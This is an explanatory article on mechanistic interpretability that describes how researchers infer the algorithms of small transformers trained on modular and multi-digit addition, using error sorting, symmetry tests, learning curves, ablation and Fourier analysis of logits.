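# Identifying circuits in small transformers from their inputs and outputs

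## What a small transformer computes and what an observer can see

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and produces a score for each token that could come next. Engineers design the training procedure, and training sets the network's weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out which steps a trained network carries out and which of its parts carry out each one.

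Some of the field's most detailed work concerns very small transformers trained on arithmetic. A researcher can record such a network's answer to every question, then ask how much of its internal algorithm can be inferred from those answers.

### Modular addition and the standard setup

The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number p, and keeping the remainder. With p = 113, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. Inputs and answers both run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

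In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) presented each number to the network as an abstract symbol with no internal structure, so the token for 5 starts out no closer to the token for 6 than to the token for 90. Any number line or circle found inside a trained network is therefore a product of training. Training resembles filling in the blanks of an operation table, a task they compare to Sudoku. They also point out that, for a prime p, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo p are the same task for the network, since renaming the symbols turns one into the other.

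In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the version that later studies often return to. Their main network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and represents each token as a vector of 128 numbers (its "width"). It has roughly 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 questions, and tested it on the rest. They made 40,000 passes over the training data with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that weights that don't help with the task fade away.

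Networks trained like this show grokking, meaning that they answer the training questions correctly early on but begin to answer unseen questions correctly only much later, often abruptly. In Nanda and colleagues' runs the delay lasted around 10,000 passes. Power and colleagues, who coined the term, report a more extreme case with division modulo 97, where training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps but accuracy on unseen questions took nearly a million to reach that level. The standard setup uses weight decay, but it is unclear how much grokking depends on it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, yet the million-step run used no weight decay. Noise from training on small batches may have had a similar effect.

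Setups differ between studies, so a result from one may not hold in another. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) keeps the same width and the same number of heads and neurons but uses a modulus of 97 and trains on half of the pairs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) uses a modulus of 59 and twice as many neurons, and trains on 90% of the pairs with far weaker weight decay.

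### From tokens to logits

The input is the three-token sequence "a b =", with positions numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the network gives its answer at the last token. The notation below simplifies the notation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which most work of this kind has adopted in some form.

The first step is the embedding. The network replaces each token with a vector of 128 numbers and adds a second vector that marks the position:

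$$x_i = W_E\, t_i + \text{pos}_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token at position i, so multiplying it by the matrix $W_E$ selects one column of $W_E$. After this step, the vector at position 0 depends only on a, the vector at position 1 depends only on b, and the vector at "=" is the same for every question.

Attention brings the two numbers together. Each head j gives every position a weight, which sets how much of that position's content it copies to "=":

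$$A^j_i = \text{softmax}_i\big[(W_K^j x_i)\cdot(W_Q^j x_2)\big]$$

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. (Many implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which the matrices can absorb.) The head passes each position's vector through two further matrices, takes the weighted mix, and adds it to what was already at "=":

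$$x' = x_2 + \sum_j \sum_i A^j_i\, W_O^j W_V^j\, x_i$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. The heads work in parallel and their contributions add up, so a researcher can split the total into one term per component and study each separately.

Next come the neurons, which belong to a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each of the 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The block then adds its output to the stream:

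$$n = \text{ReLU}(W_{in}\, x' + b_{in}), \qquad x'' = x' + W_{out}\, n + b_{out}$$

Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at "=" into 113 logits. A logit is the raw score for one possible answer, before the scores become probabilities. Write L(a, b, c) for the logit of candidate answer c on the question (a, b):

$$L(a,b,\cdot) = W_U\, x'', \qquad P(c \mid a,b) = \frac{e^{L(a,b,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{L(a,b,c')}}$$

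Adding the same constant k to all 113 logits for a question doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor $e^k$ appears in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. The constant can differ from one question to the next. Only differences between logits on the same question affect the probabilities, so anyone who compares logits across questions or networks has to fix the constant first, for instance by subtracting each question's average logit.

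The trained network is simpler in practice than its equations. Nanda and colleagues found that "=" gives only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention to itself, so each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b. They also found that removing the direct route around the MLP left accuracy unchanged. To a good approximation, therefore, the logits are $W_U W_{out}\, n$, and each logit is a weighted sum of 512 neuron activities.

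### Mechanisms and circuits

Even a complete record of a transformer's outputs could not determine its weights. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Renumbering the neurons also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for a coarser description than a list of weights.

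A mechanism is the algorithm a network carries out, together with where in the network each step happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies to neural networks a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. On either account, an algorithm is only a proposal until its steps are located in the network, and a list of important neurons is incomplete without an account of what they do. Williams and colleagues add that a mechanism can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, just as a biologist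 can describe an organ or its cells.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as part of a diagram of the whole computation, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. A claim about a circuit can be right about where a computation happens without explaining how it works. In a one-layer network with four heads and one MLP block, a researcher learns little from a circuit made of whole components, because there are so few to choose from. Studies of modular addition usually divide the network more finely, treating each group of neurons that responds to the same frequency as a separate circuit.

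### Three strengths of behavioural evidence

Barez and colleagues make the usual distinction between behavioural study, which treats a model as a black box and looks at pairs of inputs and outputs, and mechanistic study, which examines activations and weights. This distinction is too coarse for working out what outputs can reveal, because "output" can mean the predicted answers, the full set of logits, or the outputs of a network whose internals someone has altered. These three kinds of output differ greatly in what they can establish.

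The predicted answers are the weakest evidence of the algorithm. For p = 113 they form a table of 12,769 entries, each the candidate with the highest logit. If the network is perfect, this is the addition table, which the researcher knew before training and which fits every correct algorithm equally well, including memorisation. The answers become informative only where the network makes mistakes, and even then they are coarse. Truong wanted to measure how networks at various stages of training respond to a disturbance, and found that 500 steps later 61% of the saved networks had accuracy below 1% and 14% had accuracy above 99%. Most differences in accuracy would have been zero, so Truong measured the loss instead, which is computed from the logits. Truong also compared raw logits to check that repeated runs were identical, because two runs that have diverged can still round to the same accuracy.

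The logit table holds far more information, because it lists L(a, b, c) for every pair and every candidate answer. That makes 113 × 113 × 113 or 1,442,897 numbers, several times the number of weights in the network. The table shows how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others, on which questions that margin shrinks, and which wrong answers come close. Two networks that answer every question correctly can differ in all of these. Suppose a network scored its candidates with a single cosine wave that completes 14 cycles over the 113 possible answers. The correct answer would score 1 and the answers eight places away would score 0.998, a near miss that only the logits would show. Fourier analysis, which breaks a table into waves, is the main tool for finding such patterns. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have neglected this kind of evidence, and recommend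 careful study of edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms.

A logit table describes a function, and more than one computation can produce the same function. For example, a program that stored all 1,442,897 numbers in the table would match the network's outputs exactly. Barez and colleagues note more generally that models with identical behaviour can differ radically internally.

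Researchers can learn more about cause by recording outputs while they alter the network's internals. The two standard methods are ablation, which replaces a component's activity with an uninformative value, and activation patching, which copies a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. In both, the researcher observes how the logits change. Because researchers infer what a component does from its effect on behaviour, Williams and colleagues conclude that the usual opposition between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading. This is a fair description of how the results are interpreted, but the methods differ in the access they require. Someone who can only submit questions and collect logits cannot ablate or patch anything, and Barez and colleagues note that activations are often inaccessible in deployed models. There are also unlimited ways to alter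 a network, whereas the number of questions is finite, and an alteration can put the network into a state that no real question produces.

### Why small models suit the work

Behavioural evidence is often criticised for depending on which inputs the researcher tried. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier with a backdoor, trained to label any picture containing a small black diamond as the digit 9. Comparisons on clean pictures do not detect the change. This criticism is much weaker for modular addition with p = 113, because a researcher can test all 12,769 possible inputs. Exhaustive testing is not possible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion prompts of just three tokens.

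Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer to compare networks by their weights alone, though their measure works only on networks built with a modified kind of layer. When they applied it to such a network learning modular addition, the network's function kept changing well after it was answering every unseen question correctly, and an observer who saw only the answers would have missed this change.

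Small networks also take little compute to train, so a researcher can repeat the experiment from different random starting points, known as seeds, to separate what training reliably produces from the accidents of a single run. Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on five key frequencies, the few that carry most of a trained network's signal. Four more runs with the same settings each relied on only three or four, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed. Five runs is a small sample, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, enough to compare populations of circuits statistically.

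Repeated training runs are not independent if they share a starting point and an order of training examples. Truong trained fifteen pairs of networks, with the two in each pair differing only in weight decay, and therefore counted each pair as a single observation.

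## First evidence: errors, symmetries and learning curves

Before transforming the logits or changing anything inside the network, a researcher can sort the network's errors by type of question, alter questions in ways that don't change the answer, and plot the loss for each part of the answer over training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake.

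### Sorting errors by type of question

Accuracy is more useful when measured separately for classes of questions that candidate algorithms would handle differently, because an overall figure doesn't show where a network fails. Multi-digit addition suits this method well because carries make some sums harder than others. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) sorted three-digit sums into five classes by which columns produce a carry. In one class, a carry from the units passes through a tens column that adds up to 9.

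Kruthoff also checked the size of the errors. The two-layer networks in the study added perfectly, but without their final MLP block they got the hundreds digit right in only 14% of the sums where the tens column alone produces a carry. In the other 86% the digit was exactly one too small. Accuracy on sums without carries stayed at 90% or more for every digit. This pattern of errors suggests that the block adds the carried one, while an overall drop in accuracy would have shown only that the block matters.

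A network that makes many mistakes on a class of questions is not using an exact algorithm there, and a network that makes none is not using a shortcut that must fail there. Errors can't distinguish between algorithms that fail on the same questions. A network that has fully learned modular addition makes no errors, so a researcher has to sort its questions by the correct logit's margin over the largest incorrect one instead.

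### Changes that leave the answer alone

In modular addition, swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged, and so does replacing (a, b) with (a+1, b−1). A perfect network predicts the same answer after either change, so the informative comparison is between its logits before and after the change, with each input's average logit subtracted.

The swap test compares L(a, b, c) with L(b, a, c) for every candidate answer c. With p = 113, there are 6,328 pairs of mirrored questions. A network that had stored each question separately would not be expected to pass. But a network that had memorised unordered pairs would pass, and after training on 30% of the questions it would also answer about 30% of the unseen ones, because its training set would have included their mirror images. The architecture can also produce the symmetry. If the network did not add a position vector to each number, the attention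 step could not distinguish the order of a and b, and the logits would match whatever the weights.

Mirrored pairs also seem to help networks learn. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), a small network learning addition modulo 53 reached at most 85% accuracy on unseen questions when the data contained only pairs whose first number was larger. A larger modulus, which made up for the lost examples, raised accuracy substantially but not to 100%.

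The shift test is stricter. If L(a+1, b−1, c) = L(a, b, c) everywhere, then repeating the shift b times turns (a, b) into (a+b, 0), so the logits depend on the two inputs only through their sum:

$$L(a,b,c) = f(a+b \bmod p,\; c)$$

The logit table then contains at most 12,769 different values. If adding 1 to both a and c also changes nothing, the logits depend only on a + b − c, and 113 values describe the whole table. Passing the shift test is evidence against memorisation of pairs, ordered or unordered, and against any method that leaves traces of the separate inputs in the logits. The test cannot distinguish between ways of computing the sum. Some networks fail it because the logit for the correct answer varies with a − b, which became a clue for distinguishing two proposed algorithms.

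Trained networks rarely pass such tests exactly, so the size of the violation matters. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) compared the largest symmetry violation in each run with the run's accuracy, using 20 seeds on each of several tasks. Runs that had reached 100% accuracy consistently showed smaller violations than runs that had not, though the threshold between the two groups was not sharp.

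### Separate learning curves

In ordinary addition, the loss can be plotted separately for each digit of the answer. The answer in modular addition is a single token, so its loss can't be split this way. Nanda and colleagues instead split it by keeping or deleting the key frequencies in the logits.

Quirke and Barez (2023, *Understanding Addition In Transformers*) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit is a token, and the network produces the six-digit answer from left to right, so it must give the leading digit before the lower digits, where carries begin. There are 10 billion possible questions, too many to test exhaustively. Training used fewer than 2 million, which makes memorisation implausible.

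The six digits had clearly different loss curves, and the loss fell fastest on the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1. Quirke and Barez concluded that the network learns the digits "semi-independently", in parallel streams of computation. The different curves rule out a single mechanism that forms all at once and serves every digit equally, but they don't show that the streams are independent.

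Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tested this independence directly in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers below 1,000, and each digit again had its own learning curve, with the highest digit learned first. They then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network failed to learn any of the lower digits, even though in this version it produced the thousands digit last. To check whether the random labels were disrupting training, they restored the correct answers and left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error rate on the lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate for random guessing. This shows that digits with separate learning curves can depend on one another, though it doesn't refute Quirke and Barez, because adding four numbers is a different task from adding two.

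The order in which a model learns parts of a task does not reliably identify its algorithm either. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a five-digit addition model whose loss fell more slowly on the higher digits, the reverse of the order Zhao and colleagues found.

Loss curves are also better for testing categories than for finding them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped the loss curves of individual answer digits by shape, without specifying categories in advance. On three-digit addition, the groups largely matched digit positions, but none isolated carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry. The figure rose to 97% when they split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, but this requires access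 to the weights.

### Inferring an algorithm for addition

Quirke and Barez chose their categories in advance, by asking what any correct method of addition must do. Within a column, it must add the two digits, keep the last digit of the result, and detect whether the column makes a carry (a sum of 10 or more) or sums to exactly 9. Between columns, it must add a carry from the column to the right and pass a carry through any column that sums to 9.

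They then sorted the questions by the hardest step each one needs. On the middle digits, the loss fell first for questions without carries, then for simple carries, but stayed erratic for carries that pass through a nine. Splitting that last class explained why. The network handled 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one nine, but had high loss on 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

Their explanation is that the network works out each digit from three columns only. Write $s_i$ for the sum of the two digits in column i, counting the units as column 0. The proposed rule is

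$$d_i = (s_i + k_i) \bmod 10, \qquad k_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{i-1} \ge 10 \\ 1 & \text{if } s_{i-1} = 9 \text{ and } s_{i-2} \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This fails on sums like 44445 + 55555 = 100000. The units column sums to 10 and every other column to 9, so the carry has to pass through every column.

| Answer digit | Sum in its own column | Sums in the next two columns to the right | Digit under the rule | Correct digit |
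|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred-thousands | 0 | 9, 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10, none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |

The rule gives 099000. Its prediction is most certain for the thousands digit, because Quirke and Barez found that the network treats the top two digits somewhat differently, but they did not work out how.

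The rule also predicts the network's failure rate. With random digits, a column has a 10% chance of summing to 9 and a 45% chance of making a carry. The rule fails when two columns that sum to 9 are immediately to the left of a column that makes a carry. This can happen in three places in a five-digit sum, so the expected failure rate is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained another one-layer network of the same kind and counted 12,621 wrong answers in a million, or 1.26%. That is close to the prediction if the test questions had random digits.

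The follow-up describes the one-layer method more simply, as using carries only from the adjacent column, and gives its answer to 555 + 446 as 0901. The earlier three-column rule would give 0001. A network that used only adjacent carries would get about 17% of random questions wrong. It would fail on 45 + 55, for example, but the original network had low loss on sums of that type. The three-column rule therefore fits the reported errors better.

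### Checking the account inside the network

Quirke and Barez also tested their account by ablation, disabling the network's activity at each of the 18 token positions in turn. Only six positions mattered, beginning with "=". Disabling the attention heads at one of these positions usually spoiled only the next answer digit. This is better evidence than the learning curves that the network calculates each digit separately.

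Disabling one particular head raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This suggests that one head is responsible for adding digits. An appendix reports the same pattern but gives a loss of 4.7 and appears to name a different head. The paper also proposes that the MLP block looks up each digit in a memorised table of 60 combinations, but does not test this.

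A follow-up by Quirke and colleagues changed the account of carrying. They trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of these made fewer than ten errors per million questions. In the accurate networks that could add, each column either makes a carry, doesn't make one, or is uncertain because its digits sum to 9. An uncertain column takes its state from the column to its right. In 44445 + 55555, the four leftmost columns are uncertain, but the units column makes a carry, so they all do, and the answer is 100000. The deeper networks begin working out carries before they have read all of the second number, whereas the one-layer network used nothing it had computed before "=".

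They checked the new account in four networks by activation patching. Swapping in activity from a question with a different deciding carry changed the answer digit that the account predicted, and swaps that kept the same carry did not. In a separate test on a five-digit network, they kept only the parts that their map of the algorithm marked as useful, about a third of the total, and the network retained 94% of its accuracy on addition. With a random selection of the same size, it retained none. The networks differed in which heads did which job and in how many backups they had.

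### A second example: two-digit subtraction

*2 digit subtraction*, a blog post, examines a one-layer transformer that subtracts numbers between 0 and 99, giving first the sign of the result and then its size. Adding 1 to both inputs preserves the answer. When the author plotted the logits of four candidate answers over all pairs (a, b), the patterns looked constant along each diagonal, where a − b is constant. Swapping the inputs should change only the sign, and the attention heads suggested how the network achieves this. One head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller, regardless of their order.

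The constant diagonals show what the logits depend on, but any method that ends by computing a − b would produce them, so the author went on to fit formulas to the neurons. Replacing the neurons' inputs with a fitted formula lowered accuracy only from 99.94% to 99.92%. Replacing their outputs with a formula lowered it to 20%, and it recovered to 98.8% only after the author enlarged some of the formula's terms without a full explanation. The author was about 85% confident in the overall account.

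### When the same errors have different causes

A network may fail on the same inputs as an algorithm without implementing it. Long carries are rare in random sums, so a network might fail on them because it has been trained on too few examples. Quirke and Barez had already made them more common in the training data, and the follow-up added more hard examples, which sped up training but didn't lower the final loss. Giving a one-layer network four or five heads didn't help, and neither did using two layers with two heads. The smallest network that did much better had two layers and three heads. This makes a shortage of examples an unlikely cause and suggests that one layer allows too few sequential steps, though it doesn't show that the network uses the three-column rule in particular.

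The format of the question can also cause failures that make a network look as if it lacks an algorithm. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With a space between digits, the best of three runs got 89% of answers completely right. Without the spaces, a network got 1% right and never learned the middle digits, which combine the most digit pairs and depend on long chains of carries. Anyone sorting only the second network's errors could reasonably have concluded that such a network can't handle carries.

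Most of the remaining errors in the spaced format were digits off by exactly one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. So would a small error in angle, even if the carry were right, because the network represents the digits 0 to 9 as points around a circle. Satariyan and colleagues leave both explanations open. Sorting the errors again might help to separate the two, because a slight mistake in one column's total changes the carry only when that total is close to a multiple of ten. A concentration of errors next to such columns would point to the carry.

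## Fourier analysis of the logits, step by step

The shift test can show that a network's logits depend on a + b, but not how the network computes the sum. Fourier analysis gives a hint by reducing the 1,442,897 numbers in the logit table to a short list of waves, which in trained networks look like terms from school trigonometry. The example throughout is Nanda and colleagues' main network, with p = 113.

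### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers, f(0) to f(112), as a constant plus 56 pairs of waves:

$$f(x) = m + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\big[A_k\cos(w_k x) + B_k\sin(w_k x)\big], \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

$$A_k = \frac{2}{113}\sum_{x=0}^{112} f(x)\cos(w_k x), \qquad B_k = \frac{2}{113}\sum_{x=0}^{112} f(x)\sin(w_k x)$$

The constant m is the average of the list. The frequency k is the number of full cycles a wave completes as x runs from 0 to 112 and wraps around to 0. There are 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 coefficients, as many as there are numbers in the list, so the transform loses no information. Frequencies above 56 would add nothing, because at whole-number values of x a wave with 113 − k cycles has the same values as one with k cycles, except that the sine changes sign.

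These waves suit modular addition because they wrap around as it does, with 112 next to 0. Adding a number to x shifts the wave without changing its frequency, so addition becomes rotation. The waves are also orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones sums to zero over the 113 points, so each wave accounts for its own share of the variance and the shares add up to 100% (Parseval's identity).

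A table with two inputs needs products of waves, such as cos(w₁₄a)·sin(w₁₄b). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 of these, again one for each entry. The method works on any quantity a researcher can record for every question. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), for example, applies it to internal activations and labels each activation with the few frequencies it contains.

### The procedure

1. Run the network on all 12,769 questions and record the 113 logits for each.
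2. Centre the table. Subtract each question's average logit, which has no effect on the probabilities, then subtract each candidate answer's average over all questions.
3. For each candidate answer c, transform the 113 × 113 table of its logits over a and b.
4. Each product wave now has 113 coefficients, one for each c. Take their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) to measure how strongly the logits use that wave.
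5. Pick out the frequencies with large norms. These are the key frequencies.
6. Fit a weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies to the whole table, and report the fraction of variance explained (FVE).
7. Do the same for an untrained network and for one that has only memorised its training data.

In Nanda and colleagues' network, only 20 of the 12,769 product waves had a norm of any size. They formed five blocks of four, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each block held the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b at the same frequency. This is what a function of a + b would produce. With $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, the school identities are

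$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

The norms alone can't establish that the network adds. A network that computed a − b would produce the same blocks, since cos(w_k(a−b)) contains the same products with a plus sign in the middle, and a norm discards signs. Step 6 settles the matter, because the formula it fits contains a + b:

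$$L(a,b,c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

Least squares chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ that make the total squared error as small as possible. On the full table the cosines are orthogonal, so each weight has its own formula:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{2}{113^3}\sum_{a,b,c} L(a,b,c)\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum (L - L_{\text{fit}})^2}{\sum (L - \bar L)^2}$$

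With just five weights, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. On balance, the 5% that the formula left out therefore made the network slightly less confident in the right answers.

The improved loss is weaker evidence than it looks. Every cosine in the formula reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so if the weights are positive, the formula answers every question correctly whatever network it came from. For example, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026) trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 31 and fitted cosines of the same kind using only the training questions. For one training method, the fit explained just 42% of the variance in the logits. The fitted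 formula still got every unseen question right, while the networks themselves got about 98% right. The formula's accuracy mostly measures whether the formula is a good way to add, rather than how well it describes the network, which is what the FVE measures.

### Comparison with untrained and memorising networks

An FVE of 95% means little without a baseline. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) provides one, using the publicly released checkpoints of a network with the same architecture, training settings and key frequencies. The paper centres the logits as in step 2, then measures how much of their variance the waves cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) explain at the five key frequencies.

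| Passes over the training data | State of the network | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Untrained | 0.0045% |
| 500 | Has memorised the training questions | 0.96% |
| 2,400 | Loss on unseen questions has begun to fall | 2.8% |
| 40,000 | Answers all 12,769 questions correctly | 96.9% |

Their measure is looser than the five-weight fit because it gives each candidate answer its own coefficients for the ten waves, 1,130 in all, and doesn't restrict how they vary with c. It explains only about two points more, which suggests that the logits vary with c almost exactly as the stricter formula requires.

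The comparison is biased because the five frequencies are the ones the finished network uses, so a memorising network with different strong frequencies would get a low score. A fairer baseline would choose the five strongest frequencies separately at each checkpoint. That could hardly close a gap between 3% and 97%, but it might matter in a study with a weaker effect.

### The algorithm Nanda and colleagues inferred

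Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds by rotation. They called the method Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the clock algorithm. It has four steps:

- The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for each key frequency, and does the same for b. This places each number at an angle on a circle, with one circle for each frequency.
- The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products, using the two identities above, to get cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). This adds the two angles.
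- The output weights compare the resulting angle with the angle of each candidate c, using $\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$.
- The logit for c is the weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

At frequency 14, each step of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle. To add 100 and 50, the number 100 is placed at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, which is the angle of 37, the right answer modulo 113. Full turns leave the angle unchanged, so no separate step is needed to take the remainder.

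A single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only just, because of near misses like the one eight places away at frequency 14. At frequency 35, the answers eight places away score −0.990, so adding the second cosine removes that near miss. The answers sixteen places away score well at both of these frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but −0.65 at frequency 52. With equal weights on all five, the totals are:

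| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The cosines all peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else, an effect called interference. The answers sixteen places away have the next-highest logits, so the right answer's logit is at least 2.41 higher than any other. Its immediate neighbours are among the least likely answers, which would be strange if the network estimated the size of the sum and then refined it. The network can bring the right answer's probability close to 1 by scaling up the weights. If every weight were 10, the lead would be 24, and the answers sixteen places away would each be about 30 billion times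 less likely than the right answer.

Larger moduli need only slightly more frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) models the logits as an equally weighted sum of cosines at randomly chosen frequencies. It derives that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to make the correct logit's lead over the others grow logarithmically too. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus increased.

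### Evidence from the weights

Logits can suggest this algorithm, but Nanda and colleagues also looked for its steps in the weights. They first applied the Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, along the 113 number tokens. Only six frequencies had a non-negligible norm. The rest of the network used five of them, so a researcher who chose key frequencies from the embedding alone would have included one too many.

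At the other end of the network, the matrix $W_L = W_U W_{out}$ converts the 512 neuron activities n into logits. They transformed it along the candidate answers and found that ten waves almost completely describe it:

$$W_L \approx \sum_k \cos(w_k c)\,u_k^{T} + \sin(w_k c)\,v_k^{T}$$

Here $\cos(w_k c)$ stands for the list of its values at all 113 answers, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are lists of 512 weights, one per neuron. The norm of the approximation error is less than 0.55% of the norm of the whole matrix. If the network uses the algorithm, the weighted sum $u_k \cdot n$ should be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and $v_k \cdot n$ to $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. At frequency 14, the two largest terms in $u_{14} \cdot n$ were $\cos(w_{14}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$, with a coefficient of 44.6, and $\sin(w_{14}a)\sin(w_{14}b)$, with a coefficient of −43.6. The coefficients are nearly equal in size and have opposite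 signs, as $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ requires. Across the ten directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, a single wave in $a+b$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. In four more runs from different seeds, the range was 92.7% to 99.3%.

These percentages add little to the logit fit. The network's logits are very nearly $W_L n$, so $u_k \cdot n$ is, up to a constant factor, the result of transforming the logits along c, which anyone with the logit table could have calculated without looking inside the network. The new information is that $W_L$ consists almost entirely of ten waves, so the logits can barely contain any other frequency along c, whatever the neurons do. Most of the 5% missing from the logit fit must therefore lie at the five key frequencies, in terms that depend on a and b in some way other than through their sum.

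None of this shows how the network computes the sum, either. The result shows that a + b is present by the end of the network, which was already clear from the network's accuracy. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of online notes on the paper, makes this objection and expresses doubt that the network really uses the identities. The doubt is reasonable because cos(w_k(a+b)) always equals the difference of two products, so finding one is the same observation as finding the other.

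The attention heads offer more direct evidence of multiplication. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention each head pays to a closely follows

$$0.5 + \alpha\big(\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b)\big) + \beta\big(\sin(w_k a) - \sin(w_k b)\big)$$

with a single frequency per head and an FVE of 98% to 99%. A head multiplies this attention by the content it copies from a, which also consists of sines and cosines, so its output contains products such as cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b). Two of the four heads work like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have almost exactly opposite patterns and copy almost the same content, so their products cancel and they only strengthen the waves already present.

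That leaves frequencies 14, 41 and 42, whose products must come mainly from the neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explain over 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the waves at that frequency. This shows that different neurons handle different frequencies, but it doesn't explain how a neuron that only replaces negative values with zero can multiply two numbers. The paper's ablations also support the importance of the five frequencies.

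### What the spectrum cannot show

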